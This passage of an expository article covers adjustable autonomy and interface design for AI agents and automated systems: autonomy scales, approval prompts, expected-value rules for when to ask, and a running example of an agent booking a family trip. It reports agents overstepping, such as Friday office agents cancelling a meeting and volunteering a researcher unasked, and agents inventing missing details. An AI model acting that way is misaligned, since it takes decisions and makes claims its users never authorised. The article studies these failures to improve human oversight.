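# Interface design for autonomous and intelligent systems: levels of autonomy, user expertise and the guidance designers have

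## What adjustable autonomy is and what the interface must do

Adjustable autonomy is a design in which a machine's level of autonomy can change while the machine is running. The level of autonomy is how much the machine is designed to do without its user's involvement. Aircraft autopilots have worked this way for decades. A pilot can let the autopilot hold the altitude while still choosing the heading. Many driver-assistance systems offer something similar, as do the AI agents that companies now sell to the general public. These agents are programs that use language models to operate a web browser or a whole computer for someone. The interface to any of these systems is what people use to set how much it may do alone, follow what it is doing and take over from it.

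In *Adjustable Autonomy for Human-Centered Autonomous Systems on Mars*, NASA engineers Dorais, Bonasso and colleagues (1998) gave an early definition of adjustable autonomy, with a crewed Mars base in mind. They observed that designers usually fix the level of autonomy in advance and at most let the user choose between automatic and manual. They wanted many settings in between, which a human user, another system or the autonomous system itself could adjust. They defined the level by four things: how complex a command the machine can execute, how many of its subsystems it runs, when it may override manual control, and how long it runs alone. A rover told to find layered rock is working at a higher level than one told to drive straight for ten metres. They wanted the crew to be able to step in at any time but rarely need to.

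### One trip at three levels

Suppose a parent wants an AI agent to help book a week in Lisbon for two adults and two children, during the school holidays, for under €3,000.

At a low level of autonomy, the parent does the booking and the agent helps on request. The parent opens an airline's site, and the agent offers to compare fares or summarise hotel reviews. The screen needs a way to summon and dismiss the agent, and it should show where each price came from. It needs little else, because the parent sees every step while doing it.

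At a middle level, the agent searches, picks the flights and the hotel, fills in the forms and stops before paying. The parent has not watched the search, so the last page before payment should show the dates, the passengers' names, the total, the cancellation terms and perhaps the cheaper flight that the agent rejected because of a five-hour stop. The parent also needs a way to refuse, to change one item without starting again, and to finish the form by hand. This kind of page is an approval prompt, a request for the user to allow or refuse one proposed action before the agent carries it out.

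At a high level of autonomy, the agent books and pays without stopping to ask. Before it starts, the screen has to show everything the parent wants to control: the budget, the acceptable airports, the card, and whether the room can be non-refundable. While the agent runs, the interface shows a log and a stop button. Afterwards, the parent needs a list of purchases with the time left to cancel each one.

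The agent is equally good at booking travel in all three versions, and in each it could pick the wrong week because schools in the next county break up seven days earlier. In the first, the parent probably notices while typing the dates. In the second, the parent notices if the prompt displays the dates prominently and the parent reads them. In the third, the mistake may surface in a confirmation email or when somebody looks at the school calendar.

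### The four jobs of the interface

At any level of autonomy, the interface must let the user set limits, show the system's state and intentions, ask the user for input, and hand over control. The relative importance of these tasks changes as the level rises.

Setting limits means fixing in advance what the agent may spend, open, send or delete. The person who sets them may not be the person using the system. *From Tool to Agent* (2026), a paper on workplace AI, notes that the worker using a system may not have chosen its level of autonomy and may not answer for the consequences. An interface for that worker should at least display the limits the employer set. Which limits are worth setting depends heavily on which actions people can undo. *Separating Capability from Permission* (2026), a governance framework for organisations, contrasts a coding agent that commits changes to a repository,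 where a programmer can reverse them, with an agent that sends commands to an industrial chemical process. Similarly, a user can reverse the booking of a refundable hotel room more easily than the purchase of a budget airline ticket.

Showing the system's state and intention supports what human-factors researchers call situation awareness. The US National Academies' report *Human-AI Teaming* (2022) uses Mica Endsley's 1988 definition of the term: perceiving the elements of a situation, understanding what they mean, and projecting their status into the near future. In the Lisbon case, the parent perceives that the agent has reserved a hotel, understands that the dates are now fixed because the room is non-refundable, and foresees that the agent will buy flights next. A screen that reads "Hotel reserved" helps the parent only with perceiving. In its review of automation for military pilots,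 the US Army Aeromedical Research Laboratory also calls for displays that show what the system is doing and what it will do next.

AI agents mostly do this job through a trace, the record of plans, steps and reasons that an agent shows its user. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as they stood at the end of 2025. Ten provided detailed action traces with visible reasoning, and six showed summarised reasoning without the detailed steps. The index was based on public documents, websites and demonstrations, with no testing, so its counts describe what companies disclose and not how well the traces work.

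Asking includes approval prompts, questions of preference ("Is a late arrival all right with the children?") and requests for things only the user has, such as a password. Every question takes up the user's attention. It also encourages automation bias, the tendency to follow an automated suggestion without checking it enough, because the quickest way past a prompt is to accept it. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a technical handbook, advises designers to counter this bias by showing uncertainty and making an agent's decisions easy to question or override. Products already limit their questions according to risk. In Staufer and colleagues' index, three agents that work through a programmer's command line required confirmation for sensitive operations such as editing files and running commands, while four browser agents stopped only for high-risk steps such as logging in and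 paying.

People can hand control to a system or take it back, in whole or in part. Dorais and colleagues describe a crew member who takes over a rover's camera while the rover continues its mission, and one who drives the rover by hand while its software keeps the driver from draining the batteries or tipping it over. In another of their examples, control changes hands within a task. The crew lifts trays of wheat onto a robot, which carries them to the harvesting area by itself. Even a stop button, the crudest form of handover, is not universal. Staufer and colleagues found documented pause or stop mechanisms for 20 of the 30 agents they studied, and none for four that run autonomously. Some business platforms let customers stop all agents at once but not individually.

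Taking over from the agent also requires more than stopping it. A parent who stops it halfway through has a hotel, no flights and perhaps four seats that an airline's page is holding for ten minutes. The parent has to know all of that to continue by hand.

### Three scales for describing autonomy

Researchers have written many scales of automation. Three of them recur throughout the literature on interfaces, and they measure different things.

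*Human and Computer Control of Undersea Teleoperators* (Sheridan and Verplank, 1978), a study of remotely operated underwater vehicles, contains the oldest scale of autonomy levels. Fully autonomous robots were not yet feasible for such work, and the scale's ten levels laid out what a designer could do short of that. Most later authors use a condensed list. The table paraphrases that list and applies each level to choosing a flight.

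| Level | What the computer does | Choosing a flight to Lisbon |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Gives no help | The parent searches and decides |
| 2 | Offers the full set of options | It lists every flight that day |
| 3 | Narrows the options to a few | It lists three flights |
| 4 | Suggests one | It recommends the 10:15 |
| 5 | Carries out the suggestion if the human approves | It buys the 10:15 after the parent clicks "yes" |
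| 6 | Gives the human limited time to veto, then acts | It buys the 10:15 in five minutes unless the parent objects |
| 7 | Acts, then always informs the human | It buys the ticket and sends a message |
| 8 | Acts, and informs the human only on request | It buys the ticket; the parent can look it up |
| 9 | Acts, and informs the human only if its own rule calls for it | It buys the ticket and reports only a price above the usual |
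| 10 | Decides and acts without regard to the human | It buys the ticket |

Levels 7, 8 and 9 differ only in what the human is told, and levels 5 and 6 differ only in what happens if the human does nothing. Much of the scale therefore describes interfaces, and a designer can move a system several levels without changing the software that picks flights.

Later writers have also applied the list to whole jobs, well beyond its original purpose. Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues (2011), in *Beyond Cooperative Robotics*, went back to the 1978 table and found that it ran to three pages, listed the human's functions in a column alongside the computer's, and had a title that limited it to "a single elemental decisive step". Booking a trip involves dozens of such steps, and an agent may be at level 3 for hotels and level 7 for seat reservations.

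Johnson and colleagues also doubt that the numbered levels form a true order. A computer that selects which three flights the parent sees may have more control than one that recommends a single flight from a list the parent can read in full. They also point out that level 6 depends on a person watching who can stop the machine, yet the table includes no stop function. Sheridan later remarked that people had taken the levels more seriously than anyone expected.

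Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens (2000) dealt with part of the problem by splitting a task into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing an action, and carrying the action out. A designer can automate each stage to a different extent. The Lisbon agent might collect and rank every fare by itself, leave the choice to the parent, and then complete the purchase by itself. A single number would not capture that pattern, which the designer needs to know because the screen has to show the most information at the stage where the human takes part.

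Experimenters often combine extent and stage into a degree of automation, which is higher when the machine takes over more of the task or a later stage of it. Researchers dispute whether this measure predicts how well people perform with a system. Some authors, including the National Academies, use "degree of automation" as a synonym for level of automation.

The third scale, from *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025), is the most useful for AI agents because it defines its five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. The paper illustrates them with one agent that has the same model, tools and shared computer at every level. Each time, the agent receives the same request, to help the user understand the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022.

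A user acting as an operator directs the work, deciding, for example, to read reports first and look at data later. The user calls the agent with a button or keyboard shortcut to get summaries or suggested code. The agent may also make suggestions unprompted, but it does not act on them until the user approves. Feng and colleagues think this level suits high-stakes work that requires a lot of expertise.

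A user in the collaborator role plans with the agent and communicates with it more than in any other role. The agent drafts the plan, and the user changes, deletes or adds steps, keeps some tasks and delegates others. Both write in a shared document, where the user can edit the agent's contributions. The user can take over the agent's work at any moment, for example if it starts inventing references or repeating the same search.

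When the user acts as a consultant, the agent plans and works for long stretches and returns to the user for advice. The user can comment, send messages, pause the agent at a step and ask it to redo earlier work, but may no longer be able to take control or edit the output freely. To move a paragraph, for example, the user may have to ask the agent to do it.

An approver can specify beforehand which actions need permission, such as anything behind a login screen. The agent displays its plan for information only. It interrupts when it needs a password, is stuck or is about to do something consequential, and the user answers yes or no. The agent might ask a consultant what the final report should look like, but it would ask an approver only to confirm a format it has already picked. The essay leaves open how to keep approvers from rubber-stamping requests, and how an agent can reliably tell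 which actions are consequential enough to ask about.

An observer has an activity log and an emergency off-switch, and nothing else.

Each role gives the user different kinds of controls, and the largest difference is between collaborator and consultant, where the user loses the ability to step in and do the work. This loss comes from how the roles are defined, and a developer could still give an approver an editable plan and a takeover button, which would be sensible for the family trip. *Delegation and Oversight* (2026), an economic model of how companies design AI products, has the provider choose separately how much autonomous action to make available and how much structure to give the user for directing it. The five roles are best read as common combinations of these two choices.

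A single product can also operate at different levels. Staufer and colleagues applied the five roles to their 30 agents and placed ordinary chat assistants at levels 1 to 3 and browser agents at levels 4 to 5, where users had few opportunities to intervene once a task had started. Business platforms were at levels 1 to 2 while a customer was building an agent, but often at levels 3 to 5 once that agent was running and responding to incoming emails or database changes. ChatGPT Agent, OpenAI's web-browsing product, ranged from level 2 to level 4. The researchers worry that when the same chat window is used both to answer questions and to act on websites, people may not anticipate which requests will have real consequences.

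### Why autonomy is separate from capability

A more capable agent is not necessarily a more autonomous one, but some scales are built on the assumption that it is. *Defining AI Agents* (2026), a survey of definitions, explains that the scale Morris and colleagues proposed in 2023 ties higher levels of autonomy to progress in general capability.

Feng and colleagues distinguish an agent's autonomy from its capability. They define capability as how well the agent performs on tests, and treat autonomy as a decision its developer makes. A very capable agent has little autonomy if it must consult its user before every action, and a mediocre one can run unattended on a simple, well-defined chore. They also separate autonomy from agency, the capacity to act on intentions, which depends partly on the tools available. A program that can only call a calculator, but does so all day without supervision,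 has low agency and high autonomy. Johnson and colleagues had drawn a similar line for robots in 2011, between self-sufficiency, which is getting by without help, and self-directedness, which is being free of outside control. The Mars rover had little self-directedness because NASA engineers controlled it tightly.

They insist on this because a designer would have nothing to decide if autonomy followed automatically from capability. Treating autonomy as a decision also exposes risks that a capability test can miss. Suppose one agent can earn money by itself and another can do so only after its user clicks "approve". A safety test that counts unaided successes will rate the second as much safer, although a single careless click makes the two nearly equivalent.

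Even their own essay does not fully separate autonomy from capability. They propose to measure autonomy with an "assisted evaluation", in which an agent first attempts a set of tasks alone and a standby user then helps a little more in each round until the agent reaches a passing score. The help it needed determines its level, and an agent that passes alone counts as level 5. But passing alone shows capability, and a developer could give the same agent less autonomy by adding approval prompts. The original definition is better for interface design because it refers to something the designer can change, though capability still affects which level is wise.

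### Who changes the level

In adaptable automation, the user changes the level of autonomy during use. In adaptive automation, the system changes it by its own rule, which may depend on elapsed time, events, or the user's performance or physical state. A parent who switches the agent from "ask before every payment" to "ask above €200" is using adaptable automation. If the agent starts asking more often by itself because fares have become erratic, the automation is adaptive.

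*Learning to Optimize Autonomy in Competence-Aware Systems* (2020) uses "adjustable autonomy" for a system that changes its own level of autonomy, while *Towards Bi-Directional Communication in Human-Swarm Teaming* (2018) uses the term only for changes that the human starts. The broad NASA sense covers both, and is older and more convenient.

People who set the level of autonomy themselves can see a change coming and prepare for it, and the National Academies report that this can bring more trust and better situation awareness. But they may be too busy to change the setting when they most need to. They may also misjudge their own performance and workload. *EEG-based performance-driven adaptive automated hazard alerting system in security surveillance support* (2022) cites evidence that people tend to be overconfident and inaccurate about both.

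Adaptive automation can take control before the user notices a problem. US Air Force fighters carry a system that takes over the controls when it detects an imminent collision with the ground. The National Academies credit it with saving several lives but note that it may make pilots complacent. *Teaming with Technology*, a review of adaptive automation in industry, found that such automation reliably lowers workload but causes problems when the switching is opaque or badly timed.

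A 2021 review by Calhoun, summarised by the National Academies, found that adaptable systems generally did better than adaptive ones on workload, task performance and user preference, though few studies were available. This is compatible with the industrial findings, since an adaptive system may do better than a fixed one and still do worse than one the user adjusts. An adaptable system needs a control that people can find and operate under pressure, while an adaptive system has to announce each change, explain it and offer a quick way to reverse it. Some designs combine the two, with the system proposing a change and the user confirming it.

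### Three kinds of expertise, and the user who has none of them

Designers have long been advised to suit a system to its user's expertise. The US Federal Aviation Administration's automation rules include this advice, and *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* lists expertise among the things that should determine an agent's interface. The advice is harder to follow than it sounds because "expertise" can mean at least three things.

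Domain expertise is knowledge of the task, such as medicine, accounting or, in the running example, travel. System experience is practice with the particular automated system, regardless of how much the user knows about the task. Skill at supervising is the ability to oversee any automation, which means knowing when to look, what to check, and when a long quiet period indicates a problem.

A user can easily have one of three kinds of expertise without the others: knowledge of the task, familiarity with the product, and experience in supervising machines. A travel agent with thirty years' experience who opens an automated booking agent for the first time will see that a 40-minute connection with two children is a mistake, but may not know how to stop the purchase. A teenager who uses the booking agent every day knows where the stop button is and which requests it often gets wrong, but has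 never heard that some countries refuse entry on a passport with less than six months left. A control-room supervisor from a power station habitually checks a machine's work against an independent source, but knows neither the fares nor the product.

The travel agent needs visible controls, the teenager needs warnings about the substance of the trip, and the supervisor needs an independent source to check against. An interface with a single switch between "beginner" and "expert" would serve at most one of them well. The five roles also demand different things of the user. A collaborator needs some experience of the agent's strengths and weaknesses to divide the work sensibly, while a consultant mainly contributes domain knowledge and preferences. An approver needs supervisory skill above all, but many consumer products assign this role to people who have never had a chance to develop it.

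A non-specialist user is someone who has not been required to train in the task, the system or the supervision of automation, regardless of their intelligence or education. A surgeon is a non-specialist user when booking a holiday or using a robot vacuum cleaner at home. Some non-specialist users may know a great deal, but the designer cannot count on it. Airline pilots, by contrast, must train in all three areas. Car drivers fall in between, because the state requires them to learn to drive but generally not to learn how to supervise the car's assistance system.

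### What each kind of evidence can show

Claims about how interfaces should differ rest on several kinds of evidence, each useful for different things. One narrow question is whether an approval prompt keeps a family from paying for a trip to Lisbon in the wrong week.

Designers can use theory to calculate when a prompt would be worth the interruption, given the chance of an error, how serious the error would be and the value of the user's time. The result depends on every assumption in the calculation, including that the user reads the prompt.

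A controlled experiment can test that assumption. Researchers show the prompt to some people and not to others, plant a wrong date, and compare how many in each group catch it. Random assignment makes this the best evidence of whether the prompt causes any difference. But participants are usually spending pretend money in a session of about an hour, and planted errors appear far more often than errors do in real use, which may keep people unusually alert.

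Records of real use cover months of activity by people with their own money at stake. They can show how often users approve, refuse, interrupt or switch the prompts off, but they are much weaker evidence of why users do these things. Users who leave the prompts on probably differ from those who turn them off, a click does not show whether the user read the text, and the company that holds the records decides what to publish.

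Accident investigations examine single cases in the most depth. Investigators can reconstruct what the display showed, what the operator understood and how many seconds remained, and they can establish that a confusing screen contributed to a crash. But because they study only failures, they don't count the times the same display prevented a failure, and they can't establish how often confusing screens contribute to crashes.

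Standards and guidelines record what committees, regulators and companies have agreed to ask of designers. They are the direct evidence on whether usable guidance exists, and for whom. Other kinds of evidence are needed to judge whether following it helps, and the answer may depend on the user. For example, a display rule that works for a crew with simulator training may not work for a parent using a phone.

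## Theory: when a system should act, ask or hand over control

Whatever level of autonomy the parent chooses for the Lisbon trip, the booking agent will repeatedly have to choose whether to go ahead, check with the parent or do nothing. Decision theory, the mathematics of choosing under uncertainty, provides a rule for making this choice. Horvitz (1999), in *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces*, applied decision theory to office software. In a mixed-initiative interface, either the user or the software can start a task, and each can build on the other's work.

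At the time, some researchers wanted software agents to act for users, and others wanted better tools for users to operate directly. Horvitz, who worked at Microsoft Research, wanted both and listed twelve principles for combining them. Software should automate a task only where this is better than doing it by hand. It should treat the user's goal as uncertain, weigh the benefits and drawbacks of acting on a guess, wait until the user is not focused on something else, and ask a question if the answer is worth the interruption. The user needs quick ways to start the service, stop it, dismiss a wrong guess and correct a partly right one. When the goal is unclear, the software should attempt less of the task and do that part correctly. The last three principles are to behave politely, remember recent exchanges and keep learning from what the user does.

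His test case was LookOut, an add-on for Microsoft's email and calendar program. Each time the user opened an email, LookOut used a classifier trained on about 1,000 messages to estimate the probability that the user would want to schedule something. It then did nothing, asked the user, or opened the calendar and filled in an appointment for the user to edit. If it could not work out the day and hour of a meeting, it displayed the likely week instead of guessing them. Users could also start LookOut by clicking an icon.

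### The expected-value rule

LookOut chose among its three options by comparing their average results. Let p be the probability that the user wants the action. Then:

Expected value of acting = p × (value of a wanted action) + (1 − p) × (value of an unwanted action)

The expected value of staying idle has the same form, and the system picks the option with the higher value. Let G be what acting gains over staying idle when the user wants the action, and L what it loses when the user does not. The two expected values are equal at the threshold probability p* = L / (L + G). If a mistake loses four times as much as a success gains, the system should be at least 80% sure that the user wants the action before it acts.

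Asking the user is a third option, with its own expected value. It is usually better than acting when the user doesn't want the action, because they can say no, and worse when they do, because the question takes time. This typically produces two thresholds for the probability that the user wants the action. The system does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two and acts above the upper one.

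Both thresholds depend on the situation. Horvitz points out that the threshold for acting rises when someone is deep in other work, because an unwanted window is worse then, and falls when someone is in a hurry, because failing to help is worse. LookOut's users could enter their own values for the outcomes or set the two thresholds directly.

Suppose the Lisbon agent has found a flight. Buying it gains 10 if it is right and loses 40 if it is wrong, asking the parent subtracts 2, and doing nothing is worth 0. Now p is the chance that the purchase is right.

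- Acting is worth 10p − 40(1 − p), or 50p − 40. It beats idleness above p = 0.8.
- Asking is worth 10p − 2 if the parent approves every right purchase and blocks every wrong one. It beats idleness above p = 0.2.
- Asking beats acting as long as 10p − 2 is greater than 50p − 40, which holds below p = 0.95.

The agent should therefore ask whenever p is between 0.2 and 0.95. At p = 0.8, for example, asking has an expected value of 6, while acting and doing nothing each have an expected value of 0.

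With a free-cancellation fare, a wrong purchase might lose only 5. Asking is then best when p is between 0.2 and 0.6, and an agent that is 70% sure should simply buy. The same agent with the same user should ask before buying the other ticket but not this one, so a designer who follows the rule would attach approval prompts to kinds of action and let the user adjust them, much as LookOut did. The rule doesn't specify what the prompt should contain. It also assumes that the agent knows p, that the parent judges every request correctly and that the answer comes at once.

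### Where the probabilities come from

LookOut had only one possible goal to consider, but an AI agent may have hundreds. In *Value of Information*, Dong, Hu and colleagues (2026) adapted the rule to agents built on language models. Their agent lists things the user might want, and a language model estimates the probability of each. For every question it could ask, the agent simulates the possible answers, re-estimates the probabilities after each one and calculates how much better its final choice would be on average. It then subtracts a penalty for asking. If the result for the best question is above zero, the agent asks it; otherwise, it acts.

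Under this method, a question is worth asking only if the answer could change what the agent does. If every affordable flight leaves in the morning, the agent gains nothing by asking the parent about departure times. The method also accounts for the stakes. *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain* (2026) instead scores a question by how far the answer moves the model's probabilities towards the user's true goal. Dong and colleagues object that measures of information alone do not directly account for how bad a mistake would be.

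Dong and colleagues tested their method on guessing games, medical diagnosis, flight choice and online shopping, using two models from 2025. It matched or beat the best hand-tuned alternative in 18 of 20 conditions. In one set of games, which mixed guessing animals with diagnosing diseases, it scored 5.01 against 3.65 when the penalty for each question was 0.05. When the penalty was 0.20, it scored −0.96, while an agent that never asked would have scored 0. With accurate probabilities, the method could not do worse on average than never asking, so the model probably overestimated how much its questions would help. The models' probabilities were also less reliable for diseases than for animals. The researchers chose the penalties themselves and did not measure how much questions bother people, so the experiment cannot show how often a real parent would put up with being asked.

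Agents that follow no such rule seem to ask too little. *AgentAbstain* (2026) reviews several tests of this. In one, all ten language models asked too few clarifying questions, and the problem got worse as conversations went on. In another, agents tended to invent missing details when they should have asked for them. This suggests that the screen should mark every detail the agent supplied itself. For example, if the parent never gave a return date, the payment page should make that obvious.

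### A user who misses mistakes

The worked example assumes that the parent judges every purchase correctly. Suppose instead that the parent approves every right purchase but catches only a share v of the wrong ones. This extension and its numbers were invented for this text as an illustration and are not part of Horvitz's model.

Asking is now worth 10p − 40(1 − p)(1 − v) − 2, because the wrong purchases that the parent misses go through at full cost. Asking has its greatest advantage at p = 0.8. Below that, doing nothing is the better alternative, and asking gains on it as p rises. Above that, acting is the better alternative, and asking loses ground to it as p rises. At p = 0.8, asking is worth 8v − 2 and both alternatives are worth 0, so asking is the best choice only if v is greater than 0.25. If v is 0.25 or less, asking is not the best choice at any value of p.

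| Share of wrong purchases the user catches | Range of p in which asking is best | Value of asking at p = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0.20 to 0.95 | 6 |
| 75% | 0.60 to 0.93 | 4 |
| 50% | 0.73 to 0.90 | 2 |
| 25% | None | 0 |

As users become less careful, the range of agent quality in which suggestions are useful shrinks, mostly at the lower end. A careful user can benefit from a poor agent's suggestions, but a careless user needs an agent that is nearly good enough to act alone.

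Users can also refuse correct purchases. If they refuse a share r of those, asking at p = 0.8 is worth −2 + 8(v − r). For someone who refuses at random, v and r are equal, so asking is worth −2 however often they refuse. A high refusal rate therefore does not prove that a prompt works.

*CAPTURE* (2026), a paper on agents that remember their users' preferences, contains a related model. In it, each question carries a fixed penalty, the answer may be wrong, and all mistakes are equally bad. An agent that follows whatever answer it gets gains by asking only if its own chance of error exceeds the penalty plus the chance of a wrong answer. The paper presents this as a result about the model and offers no evidence on how accurate people's answers are.

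The theory implies that an agent should never ask for approval from a novice who catches only 20% of wrong purchases. It should do nothing below p = 0.8 and buy without asking above it, which gives the agent the most autonomy with the users least able to check its work. Few designers would want that. They can instead reduce the loss from mistakes, for instance by restricting the agent to refundable bookings, or make mistakes easier to catch, for instance by showing the flight dates alongside the school calendar. At p = 0.8, raising the catch rate v from 50% to 75% helps as much as removing the burden of asking entirely.

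Better still, the agent can ask the novice a different question, because the share v depends on the question as well as the person. A parent who knows nothing about baggage rules probably knows when school breaks up, so "When do the holidays start?" is a better question for that parent than "Approve this purchase?"

An expert who catches 90% of wrong purchases should get a prompt whenever p is between about 0.43 and 0.94. But experts' time may be expensive, and if interrupting a busy travel agent costs 6 instead of 2, asking is never the best choice unless the agent catches more than three-quarters of the mistakes. Expertise therefore has no fixed effect on how often a system should ask. Domain expertise tends to raise v, while experience with the system may make prompts quicker to read but easier to approve without reading.

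### A user who does not answer

When the user didn't respond, LookOut waited a while, made an apologetic gesture and disappeared. It waited longer if it estimated that the user probably wanted help. A short delay in scheduling an appointment does little harm, but a user's silence does more harm when other people are waiting.

*Towards Adjustable Autonomy for the Real World* (Scerri, Pynadath and Tambe, 2002) describes an office assistant that the researchers built for their own group at the University of Southern California. Each member had a software agent called Friday, which could reschedule meetings, order lunch and volunteer its user to give a talk. In the first version, Friday learned from examples when to decide and when to ask. After asking, it waited indefinitely for an answer, while colleagues sat in a meeting room wondering whether its user was coming. The researchers then added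 a time limit, so that Friday made the decision itself after five minutes without an answer.

This produced some failures. One Friday agent cancelled the group's weekly research meeting because its user had not replied in time. Another volunteered Tambe for a presentation he did not want to give. A third delayed a meeting almost 50 times, five minutes at a time, correctly following a rule it had learned.

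Their solution was the transfer-of-control strategy, a planned sequence of handovers and delays. They write the five-minute version as H(5)A, meaning the human has control for five minutes and then the agent decides. A longer strategy might ask the user, postpone the meeting by 15 minutes to give the user more time to answer, ask again and only then let the agent decide. The system can also pass the decision to another person. To compare strategies, it needs estimates of how good each party's decision is likely to be, how soon each is likely to answer, how fast the harm from waiting grows, and how much harm a delay would cause and prevent.

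No single strategy was always best. The agent should take back a decision once the expected loss from waiting longer exceeds the advantage of the user's judgement over its own. Extra time helps most when the user is moderately likely to answer, because a user who is about to reply does not need it and one who is out of reach will not use it. In the researchers' model of a small meeting with the user in the office, an immediate decision by the agent scored 14.8, asking and waiting indefinitely scored −277, and asking first and then deciding scored 41.9. For a large meeting where the user had only a passive role and was away from the department, asking first scored no higher than deciding at once.

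Ten people used the system heavily between June and December 2000, and it monitored nearly 700 meetings. After the researchers replaced the five-minute rule, Friday never repeated its worst mistakes. That is encouraging, but the users were the researchers' own group, and there was no comparison group. Some users began arriving a minute or two early in case Friday treated them as late and postponed the meeting. Several also wanted firm limits, so Scerri and colleagues built a screen on which users could forbid or require particular actions. Some banned moving meetings to lunchtime. No individual was willing or able to write as many as ten such rules, and even a set of ten pooled from all the users left many decisions to the software.

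If an agent asks and gets no answer in time, it should do whatever it would do if it could not ask at all. With the Lisbon numbers, suppose the parent judges every request correctly but answers only half of them in time. If p is 0.9, asking is worth 5 if the agent buys when no answer comes, the same as buying at once, and 2.5 if it drops the purchase. If p is 0.6, asking is worth −4 if the agent buys when no answer comes and 1 if it drops the purchase.

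A prompt designed this way has to state its deadline and its default, for instance that the airline will hold the seats until 14:10 and the agent will then release them. It also needs a button for requesting more time, if more is available, and perhaps the name of the other parent, whom the agent will try next. Horvitz's rule requires none of these. Both theories deal with who makes a decision, but not with what the person must know to make it well.

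### Designing for shared work

Johnson, Bradshaw and colleagues, who criticised the ten-level scale in 2011, later proposed a design method that starts from this gap. Their paper *Coactive Design* (2014) argues that dividing a task between person and machine leaves out most of what makes joint work succeed. Partners depend on each other even when each could do the job alone. Some dependencies are unavoidable, as when a robot cannot lift a load without help, while others are useful but optional, as when one partner warns the other to watch their step.

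An interface that supports such work needs three properties. Observability means each partner can see the relevant parts of the other's status and knowledge of the task and its surroundings. Predictability means each acts in ways the other can rely on when planning. Directability means each can influence what the other does, by command, suggestion or warning.

The method turns these into requirements by having designers break the task into small steps and rate, for each step, how well each partner could perform it and how well the other could help. One example is an earlier robot that could steer around obstacles but sometimes misjudged which ones it could drive through. For a person to help, the person had to see the obstacle, the robot had to ask before going on, and the answer had to change its route. The robot's designer met all three requirements with an approval prompt on a handheld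 screen, which showed a picture of the obstacle and a yes-or-no question.

Johnson and colleagues used the method in a 2013 competition run by DARPA, the US military's research agency. Teams remotely operated a simulated humanoid robot that had to walk over rough ground, drive a car and connect a hose. To pick up the hose, the operator dragged a virtual arm into position on screen. The virtual arm was green if the robot's arm could reach that position and red if it could not.

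The team also tried to automate the grasp with a recorded sequence of movements. This failed repeatedly because the robot could not detect whether it had hold of the hose and the operator could not check. The team then played the sequence one step at a time and displayed each movement in advance, but one bad step meant starting again. In the final version, the operator could change, repeat or skip any step. Over five runs of the hose task, the operator made an average of seven corrections per run. Eight of the 50 sequences failed, and the team recovered from all eight.

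The team came first, with 52 of 60 points against 39 for the runner-up. A competition result cannot separate the effect of the design method from the skill of the engineers or the operator, who was also on the team. The history of the grasping sequence is better evidence, because the robot and the task stayed the same while the controls changed, but it is one team's account of its own development work.

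Of these theories, this one gives designers the most detail about what to put in an interface. A designer applying it to the Lisbon trip would start from the fact that the agent fills in dates reliably but may not know the school calendar, which the parent does know. The parent therefore has to see the dates before the agent searches, know that the agent will wait for a correction, and be able to change the dates without losing the rest of the plan. The parent needs much less visibility and control when the agent compares 200 fares, because the agent does this well and the parent can add little. The drawback is that every task requires a lot of analysis, and a general-purpose agent performs tasks that its designers never listed. Johnson and colleagues also warn against showing everything, since too much information can be as harmful as too little.

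### Automation and control as separate dimensions

Shneiderman (2020), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence*, objects to the single scale for a different reason. He calls the scale "mind-limiting" because it implies that every increase in automation must reduce human control. He puts automation and human control on separate axes and urges designers to aim for high levels of both.

*Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)* (2026) restates these ideas and uses the two axes to distinguish two kinds of failure. Over-automation is when the machine does a great deal and people can do little about it. Over-control is when people keep control of so much that they lose the benefit of the machine. On a single scale, a designer can fix over-automation only by automating less, but with two axes the designer can keep the automation and add controls. The Lisbon agent could still do all the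 searching and form-filling while the parent gets a spending limit, an editable itinerary and a way to cancel each booking.

The two axes are not always independent, however. The fighters' ground-collision system works because it overrides the pilot. *Human-controllable AI* (2025) gives the example of trading software that could destabilise a market before any trader had time to react. A stop button would give traders almost no control, even though it would appear to. When a system acts faster than people can respond, they have to control it beforehand, through limits on price or volume. Shneiderman's diagram helps designers notice that a design lacks controls, but they need something more detailed, such as the coactive method, to decide which controls to add.

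### Levels as a planning aid

Some researchers still defend levels of automation. David Kaber, a human-factors researcher at North Carolina State University, did so in a paper that opened a special issue on the subject. Jamieson and Skraaning report in their reply, *Levels of automation in human factors models for automation design*, that Kaber concedes the experimental results are inconsistent. But he finds levels "handy" and considers them the best that human-factors research can offer designers until something replaces them. As evidence of their usefulness, he cites the six levels of driving automation adopted by SAE, an engineering body that sets vehicle standards.

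Jamieson and Skraaning, who have spent two decades on simulator studies of process control, reply that the lack of a replacement is no reason to keep the faulty concept of levels. They report that several airlines wrote policies that sorted cockpit automation into a fixed hierarchy and later abandoned it. Pilots switch the autopilot, the automatic throttle and the flight-management computer on and off separately, and the combinations cannot be ranked in a single order. The airlines now let pilots use whatever combination suits the situation. They also describe a 2014 workshop on automated oil drilling, where a speaker whose group had been reviewing two well-known scales over several meetings asked whether anyone found them useful, and nobody said yes.

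These examples are evidence against using levels of autonomy as an operating policy or a detailed design method, but levels are still useful early in a project. Choosing one helps designers quickly decide whether the product needs an approval page, a countdown with a cancel button or a list of purchases already made. The level does not determine what those screens should contain.

Problems start when the autonomy level used for planning becomes a control in the finished product. Users need separate settings to let the agent act freely on seats but not on hotels or payments, because a single slider applies one level to all three. The airlines' hierarchy could not describe a cockpit for the same reason.

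## Laboratory and simulator experiments on how much to automate

The expected-value rule requires numbers that have to be measured, such as the share of a machine's mistakes that people catch. Since about 1990, experimenters have tried to measure how people's performance changes as a machine does more of the work. In a typical study, volunteers control simulated air traffic or industrial processes with varying amounts of help from a computer. At some point the computer stops working or gives bad advice, and the researchers record how the volunteers cope.

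Many researchers expect that the more a machine does, the better the results will be while it works and the worse they will be when it fails. They call this trade-off the lumberjack effect, after the idea that taller trees fall harder.

### What 18 experiments found

The main evidence for the trade-off is a 2014 meta-analysis that statistically pooled the results of 18 experiments, each comparing at least two degrees of automation ("DOA"). Wickens, Onnasch and colleagues, whose group carried out the analysis, describe it in *Absence of DOA Effect But No Proper Test of the Lumberjack Effect*.

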